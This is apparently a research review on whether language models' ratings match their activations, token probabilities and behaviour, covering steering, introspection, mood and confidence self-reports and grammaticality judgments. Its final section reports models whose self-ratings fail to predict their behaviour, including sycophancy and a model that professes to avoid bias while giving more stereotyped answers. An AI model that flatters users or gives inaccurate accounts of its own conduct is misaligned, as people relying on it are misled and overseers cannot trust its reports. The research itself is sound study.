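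Forced choice thus picks up something specific to the individual model, but on average not much. Structure that all models share is still useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model has taken a scene to be a hospital, just as Krumhansl and Kessler used templates from one group of listeners to interpret the ratings of another. But if the researcher wants to know what is peculiar to one model's concept of a hospital, only the small part specific to that model helps. In either case, it would be worth checking whether a model's ratings match its own activations better than they match another model's.

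Similarity scores between models can also be misleading. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that widely used scores tend to rise with the size of the hidden states, even if two models have nothing in common. Reporting the best match over many layers inflates the scores further, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of comparisons. To correct for both effects, they shuffle which item goes with which hidden state, repeat the whole calculation many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds the shuffled results. After this correction, the tendency of larger models to resemble one another more in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement on which items are neighbours remained.

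Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over layers, which avoids having to pick the best one. Their results for neighbours are far above chance. Two unrelated models would share a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of each item's *k* nearest neighbours among *n* items, which is 0.1% for five neighbours among 5,000 nouns. In their study, a model and the consensus shared 51%.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that models share only neighbourhoods. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and finds that vision and language models also agree on many of these links, and so on part of the overall structure. The models agree much less on exact distances. This suggests that a probe-tone test should rely more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are.

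Some of the structure that models share does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models with random weights resembled one another more than trained models did. The study attributes this to their common architecture and concludes that models start out very similar and diverge during training.

### Where the shared structure comes from

Much of the rest probably comes from the text that models learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain in this way why the months form a circle inside language models. Let *P<sub>i</sub>* be the frequency of month *i* in a large body of text and *P<sub>ij</sub>* the frequency with which months *i* and *j* occur near each other. In Wikipedia, they found that to a good approximation

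$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij}),$$

where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of months between the two, going the shorter way round the year, and *C* is a function that falls as the gap grows. April and May thus occur together about as readily as September and October, once one allows for how common each word is.

Simple word-vector models learn only from such statistics. For these models, Karkada and colleagues proved that the vector of month *m* must consist of waves (apart from a constant factor):

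$$w_m = \left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\right)$$

The first two numbers place the months evenly around a circle. The later pairs add faster waves, but their sizes *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and so on shrink steadily, so the circle dominates. The months form a circle for the same mathematical reason as the keys do on the listeners' map, since moving every month forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged. The researchers found the predicted shape in both word vectors and the hidden states of large language models.

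They then deleted from the statistics how often months occur near one another. The months (leaving out May, which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. These words were enough to restore the circle, but words with no season, such as "one" and "two", were not.

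A model's answers and its activations may both reflect the seasons because the training text does, even if the model doesn't use the circle in its activations to produce the answers. The same could be true of the association between hospitals and bandages.

### Ratings of numbers

A study of numbers comes closest to checking actual ratings against activations. In Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, six models rated the similarity of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can treat 785 as a quantity or as a string of three digits. Two quantities are close if their ratio is near 1, while two strings are close if changing a few digits turns one into the other. As a quantity, 785 is closer to 791 than to 685, but as a string it is closer to 685, which differs from it by only one digit.

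Closeness in size alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings on average, closeness in spelling alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The share that spelling explained rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as strings, with a programmer's label, and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers. The items were the same each time, so the context must have caused the shift, as a change of key shifts listeners' ratings. But the prompt named the category outright, so the model didn't have to infer it from a passage.

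The researchers then trained two linear probes on hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, taken just before the model gave its rating. One probe predicted the distance in size and the other the distance in spelling. Across 250,000 pairs, the size probe's output correlated .92 with the true distance in size, but also .39 with the distance in spelling. The spelling probe's output correlated .65 with the distance in spelling and .53 with the distance in size. The researchers conclude that the hidden states mix the two kinds of distance, as the ratings do.

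Some of that mixing would appear in any case, because the two distances overlap. Numbers such as 331 and 335 are close by both measures. The overlap is also why the separate shares of 61% and 21% add up to more than the 73% that both distances explain together. The linear probes learned to predict the theoretical distances, not the model's ratings. They show that the hidden states contain the information needed to produce such ratings. Correlating the probes' output with the ratings, pair by pair, would be a more direct test.

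The ratings were also a poor guide to what the models did with numbers. Spelling explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in those of Llama-3.1-70B. In another task, the models had to choose the closer substitute for a chemical concentration of 785 parts per million, either 685 or 791. GPT-4o chose the number with the more similar spelling, in this case 685, in only 0.02% of such problems, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11%. Spelling evidently affected GPT-4o's answers when it was asked about similarity in general, but not when the question was clearly about quantity.

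### Changing the activations

Schiekiera and colleagues' evidence and the evidence from numbers are both correlational. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, went further by changing a model's activations and observing its output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the probability of each of the seven days as the answer. Most of the probability went to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours, so the seven probabilities already formed a kind of profile.

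The researchers grouped the questions by their correct answer and averaged the hidden states in each group, using layer 28 of 32. They averaged the probabilities as well, and then drew a smooth curve through the seven averages of each kind. Both curves were loops with the days in order. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* were, they used the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

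They measured distance along the loop of probabilities by adding up small steps of this kind, and along the loop of hidden states by adding up ordinary distances. The two sets of distances correlated at .99 for days and .89 for months. When they instead used straight-line distances between hidden states, the correlations fell to .89 and .53. An ordinary RSA, which ignores the curve, can therefore make answers and activations look less alike than they are.

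For the causal test, the researchers replaced the model's hidden state with a series of points along the loop, for example from Monday to Thursday. The probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved the hidden state in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Midway, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single possible answer. The researchers also searched for hidden states that would make the probabilities change in the natural order, and the states they found lay close to the loop.

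These experiments are good evidence that the arrangement of days in the activations shapes the model's output. They meet the hardest of the four standards for transferring the probe-tone method, which is that changing the activations must change the whole profile as predicted. But they meet it only for token probabilities, not for ratings, and at a layer close to the output, where one would expect the activations and the output to be closely connected.

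The seven items were also the possible answers to the question. This is like asking listeners to name the key and recording how strongly they lean towards each key. A closer counterpart to the probe-tone method would have the model read a story set on an unnamed day and rate how well a school run, a church service or an office meeting would fit. Steering the hidden states from Sunday to Monday should then lower the rating of the church service and raise the other two.

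## Does asking for a rating disturb the state being measured?

A researcher who compares a model's ratings with its hidden states has to choose between the states at the end of the passage and those just before the model answers the question. If the two differ a lot, a rating could match the later states and reveal little about what the model had gathered from the passage.

Martorell and Bianchi cite a finding from psychology that asking people to report an emotion can change their physiological response to it. They test for a similar effect in language models that rate their own mood.

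A question that follows a passage can't alter the hidden states a language model has already computed for the passage, because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. The model can still use those states when it answers. But the question adds new hidden states, and the model may base its rating on those instead.

### A hundred conversations

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters: three Llama models, four Gemma models and one Qwen model. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday matters such as baking sourdough. The other forty, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out one end of one of four scales: sad to happy (wellbeing), bored to interested, distracted to focused, and planning to impulsive.

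After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now", from 0 to 9. They never put the question or the answer into the original conversation, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones. They collected 1,000 ratings for each of the 32 combinations of eight models and four states.

They measured the same states with linear probes, using the difference between responses that the model wrote under opposite instructions. To check these probes, they steered pairs of responses in opposite directions and had another model judge which one sounded happier, more focused and so on. The judge was right between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the combination. The linear probes evidently pick up something about the tone of a model's writing, whether or not that tone counts as a mood.

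The researchers read each linear probe at four positions:

| Position | What the researchers read |
|---|---|
| Start | The token that opens the model's latest response |
| Prior | The average over that whole response |
| Next | The token that opens the model's following response in the original conversation |
| Post | The token that opens the model's answer to the rating question |

Post and Next are each a single token after a new user message, but the message before Post asks for a rating, while the one before Next is ordinary. A difference between them must therefore come from the rating question. Comparing Post with Prior would not isolate the question's effect, because Prior is an average and because any new message could change the model's state.

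### Which state the rating follows

Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness rose by 0.70 points on average, while the linear probe's score for happiness fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same mismatch, and only impulsivity rose by both measures.

A rating could still follow the smaller ups and downs of a state, so the researchers removed the average trend across turns. The numbers below show how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of the linear probe, averaged over the eight models:

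| State | Prior | Post | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | .11 | .33 | .04 |
| Interest | .02 | .27 | −.02 |
| Focus | .03 | .09 | .03 |
| Impulsivity | .03 | .09 | .01 |

The ratings were much more closely associated with the state after the question than with the state before it. In the combinations with a significant positive association, the linear probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings at Prior and 13.6% at Post. Selecting only the significant combinations inflates both figures. Over all 32, they were 1.0% and 8.4%, so most of the variance remained unexplained even after the question. The results at Start were close to those at Prior, so single tokens don't simply give stronger associations.

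The question was about how the model felt "right now", whereas Prior measures the previous response. The researchers therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that response. With this wording, the association with Prior rose by no more than .05 and never exceeded .11.

The model computes its digit from the hidden state at the Post token, so the higher figures there may arise because the linear probe picked up part of that calculation, not because the model was reporting a mood. The happiness rating's association with the linear probe also depended on the question asked. It was .33 after the question about happiness, but only .07 after a question about the length of the model's last response.

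An earlier version of the study, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reported correlations of .40 to .76 between the ratings of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and its state before the question. The later version reports corresponding associations of .01 to .06 for the same model. Removing the trend across turns can't fully explain the change, because the earlier version found correlations of .26 to .65 within the first turn alone. The later version also used more conversations and a different formula for the linear probes, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. The later version deserves more weight because it covers more models and has better controls, but the reversal suggests that such results depend heavily on the details of the measurement.

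### Questions about anything shift the state

To measure how far the question moved the state, Martorell and Bianchi compared the average score *s* at Post with the average at Next, in standard deviations of Next:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{s}_{\mathrm{Post}}-\bar{s}_{\mathrm{Next}}}{\mathrm{SD}(s_{\mathrm{Next}})}$$

The median size of the shift was 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the models' activations moved towards the sad, bored, distracted and impulsive ends of the scales, although in the three larger Gemma models they moved towards the focused end instead of the distracted one.

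The question about length had almost the same effect. It moved the linear probe for happiness by −2.9 standard deviations, compared with −2.8 for the question about happiness, and the probe for interest by −5.2, compared with −5.3. Questions about how formal the last response was, or how happy the user seemed, also caused large shifts, so the question didn't have to be about the model's own mood.

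The question also removed most of the differences between conversations, which does more harm than moving them all by the same amount. In the median combination, the scores at Post were a fifth as spread out as those at Next. The order of the conversations changed too. Scores at Post and Next correlated at most .17, although both follow the same conversation and differ only in the user's last message. Scores at Start and Next, which are a whole turn apart, correlated between .41 and .58, depending on the state.

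The shift may be partly due to the wording of the questions, which all used the same template with an instruction to output only a number. The linear probes came from responses written in sentences, so a model about to write a single digit might score as bored and curt for that reason alone. Letting the model write a sentence before its rating would help show whether the shift comes from the question or from the number-only instruction.

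### Steering before and after the question

Steering a model during the conversation, the question and the answer moved its rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, and in the opposite direction in two. The average difference in rating between steering towards one end of the scale and steering towards the other was 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other states. The ratings therefore depend on the activations, but this test can't show whether they depend on those before the question or those after it.

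To separate them, the researchers steered the Llama model with 3 billion parameters during only part of the text. The table shows how many points the rating changed:

| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

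Steering before the question moved the linear probe's score for the last response by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but it barely changed the rating, except for focus. The model mostly didn't use the altered hidden states when it answered, although it had access to them.

This evidence is more direct than the correlations, but it comes from one small model. The happiness result is also weak, because 7 of 20 random directions moved this model's happiness rating more than the happiness direction did.

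### Ratings that follow the wrong state

If a rating of focus measures focus, it should follow the linear probe for focus more closely than the other three probes. But a rating followed its own linear probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and random matching would give 8. In the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the focus rating had an association of .67 with the linear probe for happiness and .03 with the one for focus. In a more sensitive test, however, ratings followed their own linear probes slightly more than chance would predict.

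Ratings of happiness and focus correlated at .42, although the linear probes for the two states were almost uncorrelated before the question (−.05). A model's rating of its own happiness was also associated with its rating of how happy the user seemed. These results suggest that the ratings partly reflect a general impression of the conversation.

### Confidence formed before anyone asks

The results for confidence ratings are very different. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, which was also the largest model Martorell and Bianchi used. The model answered trivia questions and was then asked to rate its confidence in each answer. The request could not have caused any sign of confidence in the hidden states that came before it.

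The researchers found such a sign at the line break immediately after the answer. Steering the hidden state there towards high or low confidence changed the later rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. When they copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence trial did not lower it.

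They then tested whether the model also worked out its confidence afresh when asked. They blocked the token just before the rating from using the hidden states of the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information could reach the rating through the many tokens in between. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the model evaluates its answer right after giving it and retrieves the result when asked.

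This evaluation contained information beyond the answer's probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in confidence ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The main findings also held for a Qwen model and a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

So asking for a rating doesn't always create the state that the rating reports. The results may differ because judging its answer can help a model notice an error, while keeping track of its mood during a conversation has no obvious use. Kumaran and colleagues also derived their direction from the difference between trials with high and low confidence, whereas Martorell and Bianchi derived theirs from the tone of responses written on instruction. A direction based on high and low ratings of happiness might reveal a state present before the request that a direction based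 on tone does not.

### Noticing a change and naming it

Experiments that plant a concept in a model's activations also suggest that models can sometimes report on earlier states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

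In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer to a later question depended on activations from before its response. Lindsey still calls the ability highly unreliable.

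*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first test with 821 concepts on two open-weight models much larger than Martorell and Bianchi's. The Qwen model detected an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". It also named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before it began to answer. Similarly, steering before the question had little effect on mood ratings. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is. This resembles the result for the mood ratings, which responded to the model's activations without following the state named in the question.

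Even the detection may be less impressive than it seems. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often wrongly reported injections in these trials. The paper also examined a separate experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. A simple classifier could predict the labels equally well from the input text alone.

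An outsider can sometimes match a model's report about itself in the same way. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, studied models' reports of their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that another model could infer the temperature from the same prompt and text, and that the first model gained no advantage by reflecting on itself. Song and colleagues argue that a process should count as introspection only if it gives more reliable information than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

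The evidence is mixed overall, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. It describes one model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. This is evidence that the first model had information about itself that the second lacked, but it needed special training to use that information in its predictions.

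A probe-tone test doesn't require introspection in this strict sense, because it is meant to reveal what the model inferred from the passage, which an outsider who read the same passage might also infer. The inference must persist until the model gives its rating, and the results on confidence show that it can.

### From moods to bandages

Martorell and Bianchi used models that are small by current standards and compressed the weights to 4 bits, which may have affected the results. The shift after a question tended to be smaller in larger models, but in Gemma 3 27B it was still 2.8 to 3.8 standard deviations, depending on the state. On average, the association with the state before the question did not increase with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family.

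In a probe-tone test, a model would rate items, such as the bandage in the hospital scene, rather than itself. The shift would probably still occur, since questions about the length of a response or the user's mood also caused one. A researcher should therefore read the hidden states both at the end of the passage and just before the rating. If the ratings match only the later states, they may reflect how the model worked out its answer rather than what it had inferred from the passage.

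A shift that changes all twelve ratings equally would not matter, because template matching uses only their relative pattern. A greater concern is that each item may change how the model interprets the passage. Suppose a passage could be set in either a hospital or a restaurant kitchen. "Bandage" might lead the model to think of a hospital, and "ladle" of a kitchen, so that both seem to fit well. The profile would then suggest that the model had both settings in mind, even if it had favoured one before the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the token probabilities of all twelve items at the end of the passage, before naming any of them.

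Examples in the prompt could also affect the ratings. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad changed the activations of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions. Misleading examples in the prompt pulled the reports towards the examples' answers, though the change to the activations stayed the same. This concern also applies to pitch ratings, because the prompts that produced GPT-3's pitch helix contained three human ratings as examples.

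The loss of information from before the question is less likely to affect probe ratings. A model can say how long its last response was without considering its mood, but it must use a scene to judge whether a bandage fits it. It can't make that judgement until someone mentions the bandage, so the rating would combine an earlier state, as with confidence, and a comparison made after the bandage is mentioned.

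The lack of specificity may not carry over either. Happiness, interest and focus each have a desirable end of the scale, so a habit of giving favourable answers would make their ratings rise and fall together. Impulsivity does not, and its ratings correlated only weakly with the others. Such a habit would distort a profile of twelve objects only if it favoured some objects over others, for example if the model rated pleasant things higher whatever the scene.

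## Where do ratings part from a model's probabilities, free answers and behaviour?

Researchers can read the probabilities a model gives the twelve items at the end of a passage without asking a question that might disturb the model's state. These probabilities often disagree with the model's ratings, so researchers can't just use whichever is more convenient. Ratings can also differ from what a model writes freely and from what it does.

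### Predicting a word and judging it

The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are", not "is". To test whether a model has learned this, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the two verbs after the phrase, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, each verb would have the same probability either way. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that the two methods gave different probabilities for all six models they tested (three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models).

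Hu and Levy used four tasks, each less like ordinary word prediction than the one before. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two endings (such as "the arrow" or "the interview" after "The archer released"), judged whether a single sentence was good English, and picked the better of two sentences. For each task, they read the relevant probabilities directly and also tried three prompts.

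Direct probabilities were nearly always more accurate than answers to prompts. The two agreed less when the task was less like predicting the next word, and when more text in the prompt separated the quoted words from the answer. When prompted, models did better if they saw both sentences together than if they judged each one alone.

Hu and Levy explain the gap with linguists' distinction between competence (what speakers know about their language) and performance (how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion). They suggest that a model's probabilities reflect its competence. To answer a prompt, the model must also interpret a question about language and report the result, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks the competence.

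The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model, because its probabilities follow directly from its weights and the text. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them reason in writing first.

If answering the question is an extra task, it should be hardest for small models. Later research supports this, since the gap between the two measures shrinks as models get larger. The models in the 2023 study were small or old by current standards, so its results may be weak evidence about today's best models.

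### When the context decides

A tone fits only in relation to a key, but most of Hu and Levy's sentences were right or wrong regardless of context. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) used 282 pairs of sentences that are all acceptable on their own. The two sentences in each pair differed only in which word was emphasised, and the text before them determined which was better. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the natural answer is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator".

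Pasternak tested 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, using eight common ways of marking emphasis, such as capitals and italics. One test compared the probabilities the model gave to two sentences. Another showed the model both sentences and asked it to choose one. A third showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable.

Probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in all 17 models. They did better than either kind of question in the smaller models, but asking for a choice worked better in some of the larger ones. The best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose.

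Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unless the text already does so. Both sentences are therefore unlikely regardless of quality, which makes their probabilities a less reliable guide to which is better. When the sentences are part of a question, the model's low probability of writing them no longer matters.

To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less for choice questions. They were now significantly more accurate than probabilities in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5.

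A good argument for using ratings in the hospital example is that they don't penalise a word for being unlikely to come next. "Stethoscope" may be improbable where the passage stops, even though a stethoscope would fit the scene perfectly.

However, the method most like a probe-tone rating, judging one sentence at a time, was the weakest. Its accuracy was close to chance with random symbols. Pasternak notes that better prompts might improve it.

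### Accuracy and gradation

A profile must also get differences of degree right. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) studied an inference that varies in strength. "John ate some cookies" strongly suggests that he did not eat all of them, while "The coffee is warm" only weakly suggests that it is not hot. The study tested six models with at most 7 billion parameters on 60 pairs of words such as "some" and "all", with each pair put into 100 sentences.

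Models nearly always drew the inference more often in their answers to prompts than in their probabilities. The two measures agreed little on individual items, with correlations from −.15 to .27 depending on the model and prompt.

The probability measure may not have been a fair test. It compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". The first has an extra word, which tends to lower its probability. Probability also reflects what people write next, which can differ from what they infer, because writers have little reason to spell out an inference they expect readers to draw.

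The prompts that offered a choice between two sentences also had a problem, because the expected answer was always number 1. The three Qwen models' choices barely varied between word pairs in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt, perhaps because the models tended to answer "1" whatever the sentences were. When these models judged one sentence at a time, their preferences usually varied from pair to pair. The choice task produced higher accuracy, but the single judgments were more useful for a profile because they preserved the differences between word pairs.

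In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, asking about each pair twice with the order swapped. Ten models gave the same letter both times on more than 95% of pairs, so their answers revealed almost nothing about their knowledge of grammar.

Only four models, all trained to follow instructions, answered consistently enough for a fair comparison. Prompts and probabilities did not differ significantly in accuracy for three of them, and probabilities were slightly more accurate for the fourth. Some of the gap in other studies may therefore come from models that can't handle the question format.

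The Ukrainian results also show a weakness of probabilities. Models often favoured expressions borrowed from Russian that usage guides reject but many Ukrainians write. One model adapted to Ukrainian chose the standard form 98.6% of the time when asked, but its probabilities favoured it only 88.6% of the time. Its answers were slightly too inconsistent to meet the study's threshold, but the difference makes sense because the question was about which sentence follows the standard, while the probabilities reflect what people write.

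### Whose judgment is it?

A model can judge sentences accurately without using its own predictions, just as a student can learn from a textbook that a construction is wrong. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They found no evidence that a model's answers about grammar and likely words predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of another, nearly identical model. As with the word associations, this matters only to researchers who want to know what is peculiar to one model.

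Pasternak considers two possibilities if judgments and probabilities draw on different knowledge. Judgments might reflect facts about language that the model has picked up, in which case only the probabilities would measure its linguistic ability. Or the two might reflect different parts of the model's ordinary work, somewhat like comprehension and production in people. A sentence the model judges is part of its input, while a sentence whose probability the researcher reads is treated as output. Pasternak favours using both measures, and notes that Song, Hu and Mahowald's conclusion rests on not finding an effect.

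Probabilities also depend on how the prompt presents the text. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and groups of animals. They then measured the probability of the same words after a reworded request to write the poem and after a request to rate it. The reworded request changed each token's probability by .010 on average, and the rating request changed it by .034. With other wordings, and in four other models, the rating request also changed probabilities more, but by a smaller margin.

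The effect was strongest at the beginning of the poem and weakened as the text went on. Instructions placed before a long hospital passage may therefore have little influence on the probabilities at its end, but could have much more if placed after it.

### Grammar in the activations

If a model's probabilities and judgments disagree, its activations might show which is right. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognise grammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token.

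The linear probes were then tested on sentences from standard grammar tests, whose errors are usually subtler than a few shuffled words. In all six models, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the sentences' probabilities did. Probabilities did better when both sentences were grammatical but only one described a plausible event. The probes therefore seem to measure something closer to grammar, while probabilities also reflect meaning and everything else that makes a sentence likely.

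Scores from the linear probes correlated only .09 to .47 with the sentences' probabilities. Another linear method predicted those probabilities from the hidden states fairly well, explaining 51% to 73% of the variation. The hidden states contain both the information the probes measure and information about probability, and the model's output combines the two.

Li and Kim (2026) tested more directly whether the two can be separated in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. For each of 25 models, they averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and used the difference between the averages as a direction. With sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, the direction worked for 13% of 67 types of grammatical contrast in the smallest model and 94% in the best one.

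They then made the examples misleading by pairing improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones. The directions' average accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, whereas a direction that measured probability would have failed. Removing directions related to qualities such as truth and plausibility also made little difference.

In comparisons of sentence pairs, the direction did up to 13 points worse than probabilities in small models and up to 7 points better in larger ones. Each method also detected some errors that the other missed. Neither probabilities nor judgments can therefore be treated as the definitive measure of what a model has learned about grammar.

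A linear probe can't play that role either, because researchers choose the examples that define it, and neither study changed the activations to see whether the model's judgments or predictions would change too. For the hospital passage, the safest approach is to collect ratings, probabilities and activations and look for passages where they disagree.

### Rating a quality and using it

Ratings can also disagree with a model's free answers, where nobody tells it what to consider. *The Grounding Gap* compares the two for abstract words such as "justice" and "art".

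In the rating task, 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about .76 on average. The study estimates that ratings from two groups of people would correlate at about .87, so the model has little room to improve.

In the free task, models named four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted these answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. The researchers calculated the share of each word's answers in each category and correlated these shares with people's. The best model's correlation was .38, compared with an estimated .97 between groups of people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the figures were .37 and .92.

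The models named too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models gave better ratings but did not reliably name more human-like properties.

The two tasks used different words and different numbers of categories, which might have exaggerated the contrast. But a comparison that accounted for this, using the 93 words common to both tasks, gave much the same result. Models reached 78% of the human level in rating and 32% in naming properties.

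It therefore seems that a rating can show that a model is able to score a quality once someone names it, without showing that the model uses that quality when it writes. Evidence from activations supports this. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into many separate features, to record features in two Gemma 3 models just before the models named properties. Some features correlated with people's ratings of qualities such as emotion and social content, mostly at between .6 and .8. For some qualities, the best feature matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

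These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best match from many candidates. Still, the models seem to have contained the information while they wrote lists that reflected little of it. Strengthening the feature for social content increased the number of social properties by 14.7%, so the feature can affect the list, but its influence may ordinarily be weak.

Another possible explanation for the verbal associations is that training has taught models to answer such requests with definitions and related terms. If so, the lists would reflect a habit of answering as much as a way of understanding words. Versions without the later stages of training were moderately closer to people, although they showed the same general pattern.

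In the study of word associations, a model's choices among fixed candidates matched its hidden states better than its free associations did, so free answers are not automatically the better evidence. People's responses also depend on the task, since tones rank differently in listeners' ratings than in their reactions.

A probe-tone question about a bandage doesn't mention hospitals, so a good profile would be evidence that the model can infer the setting from the passage when asked about objects. The model might still not use the setting when it continues the story.

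### Self-ratings and behaviour

The widest gaps are between how models rate themselves and how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then tested their behaviour in tasks involving risk and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The models' answers described coherent personalities, but these mostly failed to predict the behaviour. Assigning a model a persona reliably changed its self-ratings but mostly not its behaviour.

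Personality questionnaires may predict a model's behaviour poorly because they measure broad traits. Such traits are poor predictors of specific behaviour in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made the comparison more direct by turning questionnaire statements into situations in which a model had to act. Across 25 models and four traits, self-ratings still predicted behaviour poorly.

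Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models about the exact behaviour they were going to test. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious. In people, such specific questions work better, correlating with behaviour at about .47. The study covered 11 models and four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and a test of implicit bias. Each model ran under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and the study's correlations measure whether its self-ratings and behaviour varied together.

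| Task | Self-rating and behaviour, same conversation | Self-rating and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one condition and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted a model's behaviour about as well as they predict people's, except for implicit bias. There, a model that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. General personality questions predicted almost nothing in the same conditions.

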